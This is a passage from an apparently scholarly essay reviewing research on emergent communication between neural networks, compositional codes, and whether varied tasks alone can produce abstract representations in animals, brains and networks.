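Here *s* is the symbol in a position, and a₁ and a₂ are the two attributes it gives the most information about. The letter I stands for mutual information, as in the colour research, and H(s) is the most information the symbol could carry. A code in which each position gives exactly one attribute scores 1. The earlier code for circles and squares that had a topographic similarity of −0.5 scores 0.5 here, because its second letter gives the shape and its first letter gives no information on its own.

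The researchers tested whether more compositional codes generalised better in 141 versions of the game and found a significant correlation in only four. This test was weak because they usually trained only ten pairs per version, so only a very strong correlation would be significant. Better evidence comes from one version with many successful runs, where codes that were over 98% accurate on new combinations had positional scores anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72.

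One of these codes, for example, used three symbols for objects with two attributes. The third symbol alone identified one attribute 89% of the time, the second identified the other 68% of the time, and the first resolved the remaining uncertainty about both. Human languages also combine meanings in a single part. The ending of "walks" marks person, number and tense at once. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) found in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* that networks' codes also tend to fuse grammatical properties.

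Compositional codes usually generalised well, although a code didn't need clearly separated parts to do so. Of the codes with a positional score above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Compositional codes were also easier for new listeners to learn. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the speaker fixed and trained new listeners of the original design, positional scores correlated at 0.87 with how fast the listeners learned and at 0.80 with their accuracy on new combinations. The correlations were weaker for listeners of other designs.

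### Listeners that memorise their speaker's code

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, disagree that compositionality and generalisation are unrelated. They argue that the usual training method hides the connection, because the listener memorises how the speaker describes the training objects. In a reconstruction game, they show that the networks' loss is the sum of two terms:

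H(X | M) + average over messages of D[ρ*(X | m) ‖ ρ(X | m)]

The first term is the information loss, which measures how uncertain about the object a listener would remain even if it knew exactly how the speaker uses each message. The second is the co-adaptation loss, which measures how far the real listener's probabilities ρ are from this ideal listener's probabilities ρ*.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a speaker sends "a" for cats and "b" for dogs. The code is unambiguous, so the information loss is zero. If the real listener gives the right animal a probability of 80%, the co-adaptation loss is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. If the speaker used "a" for both animals, even an ideal listener would have to guess, and the information loss would be one bit.

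Rita and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes. The information loss fell almost to zero on both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation loss fell on familiar objects but rose on new ones. So the speaker's messages for new objects were unambiguous, but the listener couldn't interpret them.

The researchers then trained a new listener after every change to the speaker's weights, stopping each listener's training when it no longer improved on objects kept aside for checking. This raised accuracy on new objects, measured with a separate listener, from 58% to 95%, and topographic similarity from 0.22 to 0.39. When they varied how long each new listener trained, the codes that generalised better were also more compositional. They suggest that Chaabouni and colleagues missed this link because ordinary training produces codes within a narrow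 range.

The difference in training data may also matter. Chaabouni's networks were trained on 90% of the possible combinations, and Rita's on less than 1%. A code with no clear parts may be good enough when few combinations are missing, but not when nearly all of them are. The connection also didn't extend to photographs. When networks were trained on a hundredth of a collection of celebrity faces, controlling the listener's training raised accuracy from 39% to 69% but didn't raise topographic similarity.

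Rita and colleagues also tested a speaker that only had to make its messages unambiguous, without having to adapt to the listener. Its code generalised about 15 percentage points worse. An unambiguous code already contains all the information a listener needs, so this is some of the most direct evidence that communication pressure can improve a code. Having to adapt to a listener that was still learning made the code easier to extend to new objects. New learners had a similar effect in Kirby's chains of human participants.

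### Frequent meanings and long messages

Learners can memorise words that come up very often. Many of the most common English verbs are irregular, such as "go" (past tense "went"), while rare verbs tend to follow rules. In *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, Sevestre and Dupoux (2025) varied how often networks had to refer to different objects. They concluded that limited exposure to examples drives compositional structure, and that frequency itself doesn't determine how compositional a message is.

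*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) examines how the frequency of meanings affects language in a model where each generation learns from the last. Frequent meanings could depart from the grammar that rarer ones followed. But when certain parts of meanings, rather than whole meanings, were frequent, the language failed to pass from one generation to the next.

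In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the opposite in neural networks: the most frequent inputs had the longest messages. The speaker network had to identify 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, in messages of up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, weighted by frequency. The same weighted average for common English words is 3.7 letters.

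The preference for long messages came mainly from the listener. Even before training, listeners responded more distinctly to the long messages that trained speakers use than to shorter codes, whereas untrained speakers didn't favour long messages. Longer messages made the listener's task easier, and the speaker wasn't penalised for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, the average fell to 7.2 symbols and frequent inputs got shorter messages, although fewer training runs succeeded. *LazImpa* (2020) combined a "lazy" speaker, which had a similar penalty, with an "impatient" listener, which had to identify the input as early as possible. Together they produced codes about as efficient as natural language. Chaabouni and colleagues note that people in an experiment with artificial languages also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort, because they were easier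 to tell apart.

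## Which communication tasks make networks refer to general categories?

Networks can pick out a single picture, or even a patch of random noise, without using any general category. Several research groups have therefore changed the game so that a message has to apply to many things at once, or to things the speaker can't see.

### One target, a set or a concept

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, compared three games. In each, the speaker saw ten targets and ten distractors, labeled as such. It sent a message of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 14, and the listener then classified each of 20 pictures as a target or distractor. Guessing would score 50%.

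In the reference game, the speaker and listener networks saw the same pictures, and the ten targets were copies of one picture, such as a particular red triangle. The set game differed only in that the targets were ten different red triangles. In the concept game, the targets were also different red triangles, but the speaker and listener saw different examples.

A single object always has both a colour and a shape, so the reference game had only 30 concepts, one for each combination of six colours and five shapes. The other two games had 312 concepts, including "blue", "not red" and "blue or rectangle". The researchers kept a fifth of the concepts out of training to test the networks on them.

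| Game | Adjusted mutual information between message and concept | Message entropy per concept | Correct judgements on unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.04 | 7.3 | 98% |
| Set | 0.59 | 3.9 | 87% |
| Concept | 0.66 | 2.4 | 75% |

The entropy measures how much the speaker's messages vary while the concept stays the same:

H(M|C) = −Σ p(m, c) log p(m|c)

It is zero if the speaker always sends the same message for a given concept. If these figures are in bits, 7.3 corresponds to about 160 equally common messages for one concept, and 2.4 to about five. The adjusted mutual information is

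[I(M;C) − E] / [max(H(M), H(C)) − E]

where E is the mutual information that would arise by chance if the messages and concepts were paired at random. It is 1 if each concept has exactly one message of its own, and about 0 if messages match concepts no better than chance. In the concept game, speakers used mostly the same sequence of five symbols for all red triangles. In the reference game, they used wildly different messages for different red triangles.

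### Why the best players had the least systematic code

In the reference game, the speaker can identify the target by its exact shade, so it doesn't need to describe the next red triangle in the same way. This probably also explains why these networks did so well on unseen concepts, since a new combination of colour and shape is no harder than a familiar one if the code ignores both.

Using a set of targets removes most of these easy solutions. Suppose pictures have 20 incidental features, each present in half of all pictures. A message about a single target can use any of the 20. The chance that ten different targets all have or all lack a given feature is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so usually the concept is the only thing they have in common.

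Mu and Goodman found that topographic similarity increased with the number of targets in both the set game and the concept game. The same was true when they replaced the shapes with photographs of birds, with all the targets from one species. With only one target, showing the speaker and the listener different pictures made the code more systematic for birds but not for shapes.

The set and concept games included harder concepts, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the reference game's. But the researchers also had each pair of networks play the other games without further training, which allows a fairer comparison. They tested the pairs from the reference game on only the 30 combinations of colour and shape.

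| Game used in training | Correct in the reference game | Correct in the set game | Correct in the concept game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 56% | 50% |
| Set | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Concept | 83% | 83% | 82% |

The messages from the reference game didn't help a listener looking at other red triangles, which scored 50%, the same as guessing. The networks trained on sets lost some accuracy in the reference game, but their code was far more systematic there. Its adjusted mutual information was 0.43, compared with 0.04 for networks trained on the reference game and 0.60 for those trained on the concept game. So the broader range of concepts in the table of results can't explain the whole difference between the codes.

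With shapes, the networks trained on sets did better in the concept game than the networks trained on the concept game itself. The networks trained on sets had always seen the same pictures as their partners, so describing sets was enough to produce a code that worked for new examples. With birds, they scored 75% in the concept game, compared with 82% for networks trained on it, so training with partners who saw different pictures helped.

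### Looking for "and" and "or"

English speakers can join the words for any two concepts with "and". Mu and Goodman tested whether the networks' codes had a similar rule. They trained small language models to imitate the speaker's messages for simple concepts such as "red" and "triangle". Then they trained another model to turn messages for "red" and "triangle" into the speaker's message for "red and triangle", and did the same for "or". If this model could produce a usable message for a combination that was not in its training data, the code must have some regular way of combining concepts.

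In the concept game, listeners judged 70% of pictures correctly with these reconstructed messages for new combinations, compared with 84% with the speaker's own messages and 56% with its message for the most similar other concept. The code was therefore partly regular, but its rules were hard to interpret. For example, one speaker's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from both parts, but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". There were too few negated concepts to test for "not".

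### Referring at different levels

People often have to choose how general to be. "Circle" is enough if everything else in view is a triangle, but not if there are two circles. *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (Ohmer, Duda and Bruni, 2022) built this choice into a game about objects with three to five attributes. The speaker received an object as a list of numbers, such as (4, 3, 1) for a circle that was red and filled, and a second list that marked each attribute as relevant or not. If the second list was (1, 0, 0), only the shape mattered. The listener had to find a circle of any colour and style among distractors chosen to match the target in all but one of the relevant attributes.

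The networks learned the game almost perfectly and could often handle levels of generality they hadn't been trained on. For one value of each attribute, such as red, the researchers removed every case where the speaker had to ignore that value from training and used those cases in the test. With four attributes of eight values each, the listener still chose correctly 94% of the time, compared with less than 10% for guessing.

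The speakers sometimes referred to general concepts by leaving out irrelevant attributes, either shortening the message or repeating the symbols for relevant ones. They also developed signals for "this attribute does not matter". In five of the six sets of objects, one to three symbols were very common in messages about the most general concepts and became rarer as the concepts became more specific. Ohmer and colleagues found these signals surprising because the speakers had more than enough possible messages to do without them.

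The codes were also partly compositional, in that speakers tended to use particular symbols for particular attribute values wherever the symbols came in the message. Kottur's networks developed a compositional code only when the researchers severely restricted their symbols, but a larger vocabulary made these codes more compositional. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that having to communicate the same attribute in many combinations and at many levels contributed to this. A speaker that has to convey "red" both with and without "circle" benefits from using separate symbols for the two.

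In this game, the speaker didn't have to work out which attributes mattered, because the second list specified them. In *Context shapes emergent communication about concepts at different levels of abstraction* (2024), Kristina Kobrock and colleagues instead let the speaker infer them from a set of targets and a set of distractors. If the targets are small blue circles, a message that means only "blue" is enough when the distractors are large red squares, but the speaker has to mention the shape when they are small blue squares. The speakers left out details mainly when the distractors had nothing in common with the targets, so some of their messages would have been ambiguous in other contexts. A network can therefore learn a message that means roughly "blue" even if all its targets are more specific.

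In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, the same group (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks could communicate about concepts more specific or more generic than those in their training. They trained some networks without the most specific concepts and others without the most generic ones, whose objects share only one attribute. Networks judged 82% to 96% of objects correctly for the missing specific concepts, but only 63% to 84% for the missing generic ones. Guessing would have given 50%. For the specific concepts, the speakers often combined familiar symbols into new messages. For the generic ones, 74% to 100% of the different messages they used had already appeared in training.

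Kobrock and colleagues argue that a speaker can combine "blue" and "circle" to describe a blue circle, but can't form a word for "blue" by combining more specific ones. However, someone who can say "small blue circle" can usually say "blue" by leaving out the other words, so the networks' difficulty with generic concepts suggests that the parts of their messages couldn't stand alone. Kobrock and colleagues also report that topographic similarity dropped almost to zero for these concepts, but this may be an artefact of the measure, so the networks' lower accuracy is better evidence of the difficulty. The measure calculates how far members of one concept are from the nearest members of another. Any blue object is one change away from a red object and at most one change away from a circle, so all pairs of one-attribute concepts are equally far apart, and there are no differences in distance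 for the messages to reflect.

### When the networks already know English colour words

All these networks started without a vocabulary, whereas people usually adapt words they already have. *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) first taught networks English colour names, using the words people had chosen to identify one of three colours for a partner. The networks then played the same game with each other for a reward. Some played only easy rounds, in which the other two colours were very different from the target, some played only hard rounds, in which the colours were similar, and others played equal numbers of both.

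"Pink" covered a narrower range of colours after the hard rounds than after the easy ones. A speaker needs a narrower word to pick out one of several similar shades than to tell pink from green. But the vocabularies had about the same number of words in all three conditions, and the words were about equally precise on average.

The researchers also measured how much more precise a speaker's words became as rounds got harder. This increase was largest in the networks that had trained on hard rounds, but even in those it was smaller than before they started playing for a reward. The networks' words had also moved away from their English meanings. A person had called one colour "sage" when it appeared among similar shades. Two networks called it "olive" before training on hard rounds, and "purple" and "gray" afterwards. The need to communicate changed how the networks used words, but it didn't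 keep those words understandable to people, because the networks' only partners were other networks.

### What the speaker can't see

In the set and concept games, and in Ohmer's hierarchy, a message must work for several cases or for a case the speaker can't see. Suppose a concept C generates the speaker's example X and, independently, the listener's example Y. The message M depends only on X, so

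I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;C)

The message can't carry more information about the listener's example than about the concept. If the speaker describes the exact shade of its own triangle, the listener learns nothing useful, because the listener's triangle has a different shade. In the reference game, the speaker's example and the listener's are the same picture, so any detail could be useful. Ben Zion and colleagues prove a related result for a game in which the listener must choose another item with the target's label. The best codes in that game are the ones that carry the most information about the label.

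A speaker's lack of information favours general categories only when the missing information is about the thing to be identified. A speaker that can't see which distractors the listener faces doesn't know which details it can safely leave out, so it has a reason to be precise. When Zhang and colleagues hid the distractors from the speaker throughout training, its words were about twice as informative as those of speakers that could see them, on a measure that rises as a word covers a narrower range of colours.

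Even small differences between what the speaker and listener see can change the code they develop. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained networks on 1.3 million photographs, with the listener choosing among 128 pictures. In one version, both networks saw the same image of the target. In the other, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures, so each network saw a different version of the target.

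| Target during training | Correct on new photographs of familiar categories | Correct on new categories | Correct on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Altered differently for each network | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

Guessing would give 0.8% accuracy, so networks that had trained with different views could no longer communicate about noise at all. They were less accurate on photographs because they had stopped using low-level details, which are reliable only when both networks see the same pixels.

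### What the designers supplied

In most of these experiments, the designers chose the categories before training began. Mu and Goodman gave their networks 14 symbols because their own descriptions of the concepts needed 14: five shapes, six colours, and "and", "or" and "not". They found broadly the same pattern with other vocabulary sizes, although training on the concept game often failed when the vocabulary was very small or very large. Their networks had to extract colour and shape from pictures, but Ohmer's and Kobrock's received the attributes as ready-made lists, so for those networks abstraction meant only deciding which entries to leave out. Ben Zion's result applies to whatever label the designer picks, so if the label were an unnatural category, the best code would convey that category.

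The networks didn't always develop the concepts the designers intended, either. In the set and concept games with shapes, they easily got stuck at about 83% accuracy by communicating only colour. The researchers had to make the speaker choose some symbols at random during training so that it would explore other codes. Even then, accuracy in the concept game was 88% on familiar concepts and 75% on unseen ones. When a listener received true descriptions of the concepts instead of a speaker's messages, it scored 99.8%. The listener could therefore learn the concepts, so most of the errors in the concept game must have come from the code the two networks had developed.

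### Communication or the demand to generalise?

Mu and Goodman varied how much their networks had to generalise, but all of the networks communicated. A network that had to generalise without communicating might have formed the same concepts.

The speaker's design gives some reason to expect this. Before composing a message, the speaker averages its representations of the ten targets. If the targets are ten different red triangles, averaging tends to cancel out their differences, whereas ten copies of one triangle have no differences to cancel. Some of the abstraction in the set and concept games may therefore happen before the speaker composes a message. Averaging doesn't explain why the concept game produced a more systematic code than the set game, since the speaker averages ten different pictures in both games.

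A direct test would start with a single network that sees ten targets and ten distractors, then sorts new pictures without sending any message. Researchers could compare it with a network that must pass what it has learned to its own later layers through five symbols, and with a speaker that sends five symbols to a separate listener. All three would need the same pictures and the same amount of training. A simple classifier could then measure how well each network represents colour and shape in combinations it has never seen. If the network without messages did as well as the others, the demand to generalise would be enough on its own, and many varied tasks with no partner could create the same demand. Any improvement from adding the symbols would be due to the narrow channel, and only a further improvement from adding the listener would show that having to be understood by another network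 helps.

Dessì and colleagues made the closest existing comparison, between their networks and SimCLR, a method for learning visual representations that has no symbols and no separate listener. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture and trains one network to represent them as similar to each other and different from other pictures. The researchers froze each system's learned representations and trained simple classifiers to recognise objects from them. The representations from the communication game were about as good as SimCLR's. This suggests that matching different views of the same thing accounts for most of the game's benefit to the networks' visual representations.

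SimCLR did worse in the game itself. When the researchers converted its output into single symbols, it chose correctly 56.9% of the time on familiar categories, compared with 81.5% for the networks that had trained with altered pictures. SimCLR had never practised using symbols, so the gap may only be due to practice. The designers also decided what both systems should ignore. Random colour changes discourage a network from relying on exact shades, which would make it harder for the network to tell ripe fruit from unripe later.

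## Can varied tasks produce abstraction without communication?

Many animals learn about the world without describing it to anybody. If any of them forms an abstract concept, communication can't be necessary for abstraction. Psychologists have often tested this with the concepts of same and different. Cups don't look like shoes, so a learner who groups a pair of identical cups with a pair of identical shoes seems to be responding to the relation within each pair.

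### Animals, infants and people who have lost language

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly past a coloured sign at the entrance to a maze and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees could then match black-and-white patterns without further training, and bees trained on smells could match colours. Honeybees dance to show each other where food is, but they do not communicate about whether two signs match.

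Monkeys can transfer a rule about difference. In *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013) taught two macaques to choose whichever of two objects they had not chosen last time. Once the monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, the researchers replaced the objects with places. Both applied the rule to places within the first session.

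In 2015 Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Dedre Gentner tested infants of seven and nine months, who could not yet talk. Infants who had seen four different pairs of matching toys could then tell new matching pairs from new mismatched ones, and so could infants who had seen mismatched pairs. Infants who had seen only one pair didn't generalise. Variety therefore helped infants find the relation before they had words for it, although they had been hearing speech all their lives.

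Researchers have argued for longer about whether apes can pass a harder test, in which an ape sees two identical apples and has to choose two identical shoes over a shoe and a cup. In the 1980s David Premack argued that chimpanzees could do this only after learning to use plastic tokens as words. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen found that chimpanzees without this language training could pass, but these animals had learned to pair one token with "same" and another with "different". They suggested that a token lets an ape match a relation as if it were an object. If so, a symbol can help an individual even without communication. Some baboons later passed without tokens, after thousands of trials. Critics such as Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli reply that an animal could succeed by noticing how varied each pair looks, without any concept of sameness.

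People with aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, often keep abstract abilities. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three patients who could no longer work out who did what to whom in a sentence but could still subtract and solve problems with brackets. Language may matter more for isolating a single property. In 2013 Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman reported that people with aphasia had more trouble picking out things that shared one property, such as a colour, than things that shared many, such as farm animals. This fits Winter and Gärdenfors's view that single dimensions depend on talk more than clusters of properties do. But all these patients had used language for decades, so the studies can't show which concepts a person could form without it.

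### An abstract representation in monkeys

Researchers can rarely tell from an animal's choices alone whether it has a concept or is using a simpler strategy, so some look at its neurons too. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey held down a button, saw one of four images and had to either release the button or keep holding it. The correct response earned a drink for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the other two. Every 50 to 70 trials, the combination of correct response and outcome changed for all four images at once, without any signal.

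The monkeys usually got the first image after a change wrong. But they then did better than chance on the other images, even though they had not yet seen them under the new arrangement. They had evidently learned that a change affects all the images together. Each arrangement is a "context", and no image shows which context is in effect. The only thing the trials in one context have in common is that they tend to occur close together in time.

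The researchers tested whether the neurons represented context abstractly by training a decoder, a simple program that uses a weighted sum of the neurons' activity to choose between two answers. Suppose a brain has one neuron for each of four kinds of trial: rewarded and unrewarded trials in each of two contexts. A decoder trained on all four kinds can identify the context perfectly by memorising which neurons belong to which context. But a decoder trained only on rewarded trials learns nothing about the other two neurons, so it has to guess on unrewarded trials. Now suppose a neuron fires in one context but not the other, whether or not there is a reward. A decoder that learns this from rewarded trials will also be right on unrewarded ones. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if a decoder can identify it in conditions that were missing from the decoder's training.

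Four images and two contexts make eight kinds of trial, and there are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four. Just before each new image, an ordinary decoder could identify most of the 35 groupings, but very few were abstract. The most abstract groupings were by the previous trial's context and by whether that trial had brought a reward. Both were abstract in all three brain areas, the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. The action the monkey had taken was abstract in the prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where an ordinary decoder could still identify it.

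Abstraction also appeared and disappeared within a trial. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder still identified the context from one of the prefrontal areas about 90% of the time, but a decoder tested on new conditions did no better than chance. The ordinary test alone would not have detected this change.

When the monkeys were about to make a mistake, their neurons represented context less abstractly. Decoders tested on new conditions were 11 percentage points less accurate in the hippocampus and about 7 points less accurate in each prefrontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding, which did not differ significantly between correct trials and errors. But ordinary decoding also fell, by 5 to 7 points, and its estimates were much less precise, which weakens the contrast. The monkeys may have erred because context was represented less abstractly or because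 the neurons carried less information about it.

The monkeys could not have known about these contexts before the experiment, so they must have formed the representation through experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports a similar change during training. Two pairs of colours, blue and green or pink and khaki, signalled the same two contexts. Early in training, neurons that distinguished the contexts with one pair of colours tended not to do so with the other (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

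*The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' account of a follow-up study in people, concludes that the hippocampus is important for quickly acquiring and using abstract knowledge. In that study, published in 2024, some patients learned the task by trial and error, while others needed verbal instructions. Both groups formed similar representations in the hippocampus, although instruction produced them faster.

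Bernardi and colleagues also trained a neural network to classify pictures of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as greater than 4 or not. The eight digits can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. A decoder could identify all 35 groupings almost perfectly, but only the two used in training became abstract. The pictures did not favour these two groupings, since a 1 looks no more like a 3 than like a 4, so the tasks alone determined which groupings became abstract.

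### What more tasks do to a representation

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023), simulated networks developed abstract representations when they learned several tasks, whether from correct answers or from rewards. They could then learn new tasks from few examples.

A geometric example suggests why the number of tasks matters. Suppose every case is a point on a flat map, and each task is to say which side of a given line the point is on. One line divides the map into two regions, so a network with one task can treat all points on the same side as identical. Five lines can create up to 16 regions and 24 lines up to 301, each with its own combination of answers. A network could memorise every region, but a point's two coordinates are enough for all the tasks, however many lines there are.

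Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, tested the idea on three collections of artificial images. For each collection they generated ten tasks, each a random function of the images' latent factors, such as shape and position. Networks trained on all ten tasks kept these factors more separate than networks trained on any one task, in almost every case by a clear margin on all four measures. But networks given representations designed to separate the factors didn't consistently do better at the tasks.

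They also tried to rebuild the original images from each network's representation. This worked well for networks trained on ten tasks and very poorly for those trained on one. So a network trained on many tasks drops less of its input, although abstraction is supposed to mean dropping what cases don't have in common. The network can still abstract if it stores several factors independently of one another, because it can then ignore position, for example, when a task concerns shape. A network trained on a single task discards a great deal, but what remains may be of no use for other tasks.

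### How graded confidence reveals a position

These experiments show that abstraction can emerge from learning several tasks, but not that it has to. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that it must emerge under certain conditions.

In their model, the true state of the world is a point with D coordinates, one for each latent factor. A learner receives a series of noisy observations of the point after a fixed function has scrambled them, much as we see a mango's ripeness only through a complicated pattern of light. The function never maps two different points to the same output. The learner has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about whether the point lies on a particular side of a boundary. The boundaries are straight in the space of latent factors but may be very crooked in the scrambled input. An optimal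 learner gives the correct probability that each answer is yes.

Suppose there are two factors, and that without the scrambling a learner's observations would average out at the point (2, 1). If the point is far from a boundary, the learner can be confident which side it is on. If it is close, noise could easily have carried the observations across. When all positions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a yes is

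p = Φ(d√t / σ)

where d is the distance from the boundary to the average, counted as positive on the "yes" side. The number of observations is t, σ is the amount of noise in each, and Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z. If we know the probability, we can work backwards to the distance. In the following examples σ/√t is 2:

| Question | Probability of yes | Distance | Positions that fit |
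|---|---|---|---|
| Is x greater than 0? | 84% | 2 | All points with x = 2 |
| Is x + y greater than 0? | 86% | 2.12 | All points with x + y = 3 |
| Is x greater than 1? | 69% | 1 | All points with x = 2 |

The distance in the second row is (2 + 1)/√2 because the boundary runs diagonally. Together, the first two answers fix the position at x = 2 and y = 1, though neither does so alone. The third question adds nothing to the first because its boundary runs in the same direction, and no number of further questions about x would provide information about y.

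With more factors and questions, the same calculation becomes

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ [(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p) + b]

Here μ is the estimated position, p is the list of probabilities, each row of C gives the direction of one boundary, and b specifies where the boundaries lie. The calculation works if the boundaries' directions span the whole space, which requires at least as many questions as factors.

The learner's answers therefore contain its best estimate of every factor, so the internal state that produced them must contain those estimates too. A linear decoder can read the factors from that state if the network turns the state into probabilities with the usual S-shaped function, which closely resembles Φ. When there are many randomly placed boundaries, the directions for different factors also become perpendicular, so reading one factor doesn't interfere with reading another.

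The theorem requires noise. A learner with perfect observations could answer every question with certainty, but its answers would then show only which side of the boundary a point is on, not how far it is from the boundary. When Vafidis and colleagues trained a network without noise, it didn't form the same map of the two factors. More noise during training let networks with three questions do about as well as networks with twelve.

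### How well trained networks match the theorem

Real networks are not optimal, so Vafidis and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which update their internal state after each observation. They then froze each network, trained a decoder on three quarters of the map to estimate both coordinates, and tested it on the remaining quarter. The decoder's median r², the proportion of variation in the true coordinates that it captured, was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when it had trained on the whole map. Noise would limit even an optimal learner to about 0.976 in this task.

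The network had trained on the whole map, but the decoder had not been trained on the last quarter. The test therefore shows that the network used the same code for a factor everywhere, not that it could handle unfamiliar inputs. Another experiment comes closer to testing that, because the researchers correlated the two factors so strongly that some combinations almost never appeared in the network's training. The decoder still did very well on those combinations at correlations up to 0.97.

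As the theorem predicts, networks generalised badly when they had fewer questions than factors and much better once they had at least as many. From that point on, transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, generalised almost perfectly. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of factors rather than the far larger number of their possible combinations, which matters for any learner with limited experience.

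Individual units in these networks usually responded to both factors, so looking for a unit devoted to one factor would not have revealed the abstraction. Most of the monkeys' neurons also responded to a mixture of variables.

### When varied tasks don't help

Many tasks don't help if they all concern the same factor. Someone who only sorts fruit by ripeness has no reason to represent its weight, however many kinds of fruit she sorts.

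Tasks may also fail to produce a common representation if the learner solves them separately. Vafidis and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two inputs was larger and whether their sum was above zero. In principle, these two questions are enough to determine both inputs, but the network answered only one at a time, with an extra signal indicating which. It developed a separate mechanism for each question, apparently using the difference for one and the sum for the other, and the researchers could no longer recover the two inputs from its activity. Alternating between tasks doesn't always cause this problem. Networks that switched between a set of straight boundaries and a set of curved ones, answering every question in a set at once, still reached an r² of 0.94 outside the decoder's training range.

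This makes the theorem harder to apply to people, who mostly do one thing at a time. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that brain circuits for tasks we have already learned keep working in the background. A person deciding whether a fruit is ripe might then also be working out, without meaning to, whether it is heavy enough to throw. The theorem requires a learner to be competent at all of its tasks, however it became so. But whether brains keep old tasks running this way is an open question.

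A third difficulty arises when one shortcut works for every task. If every heavy object in a learner's experience is also large, the learner can answer all questions about weight by judging size, and more questions about the same objects won't expose the mistake. The learner needs varied objects as well as varied tasks. In the experiment with correlated factors, performance dropped sharply when the correlation reached 1, but a correlation of 0.97 had caused little trouble, so even a few small heavy objects might be enough to prevent the mistake.

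### What the tasks leave open

The theorem does not guarantee that the network learns a set of concepts. If a linear decoder can read sweetness and softness from the representation, it can read any weighted sum of them just as easily, and nothing singles out sweetness and softness as the natural factors. The representation is also continuous, so it has no boundaries between sweet and sour except those that the tasks impose. Freyd expected people to develop preferred dimensions and sharp categories by sharing knowledge. Varied tasks could therefore give a learner the representation, and communication could still determine which of its directions and regions get names.

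Communication is also a source of tasks. In Bengio's theory, a word is useful because the hearer has to predict it, and predicting whether someone will call a fruit "ripe" is a yes-or-no question like those in the theorem. The mathematics is the same whether the learner gets the answer from a speaker or from eating the fruit and getting a stomach ache. On this view, talking to people gives a learner many more questions to answer, including questions about things she can't see or handle. Communication would therefore help greatly with abstraction but wouldn't be necessary for it.

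### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues covers only yes-or-no questions about well-defined factors. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue more broadly that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more likely any two solutions are to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop this argument mathematically in *Contravariance Theory*. Many networks could tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories. Adding tasks has a similar effect, because the networks that can solve two tasks are a subset of those that can solve the first.

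But having fewer solutions doesn't necessarily make them more similar. In Lewis's game with rain, sun and two flags, only two codes work perfectly, and they are exact opposites. A larger network also has more ways to solve the same task, including many with parts that do nothing useful.

Yamins and Nayebi therefore restrict their results to minimal networks, which have no redundant units. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from differences in scale. Many networks use units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, where their response changes abruptly. A linear formula can't move this abrupt change from one unit to a mixture of several, so if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every unit in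 the earlier layer whose threshold matters for the task must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a layer has 100 units and any network of that design needs at least 60 whose thresholds matter to solve the task, at least 60% of the units must match.

A further theorem shows that if minimal networks are weakly aligned at the last layer being compared, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier ones, except for rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar solutions to hard tasks are probably inevitable. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether brains and trained networks are minimal enough, or whether learning tends to avoid those rare settings.

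The starting assumption is also hard to satisfy. Two networks can give the same correct answers with quite different degrees of confidence, so they may not be weakly aligned even at the end. Alignment does not imply abstraction either, because two networks that rely on the same shortcut could match unit for unit.

### Would separate learners agree?

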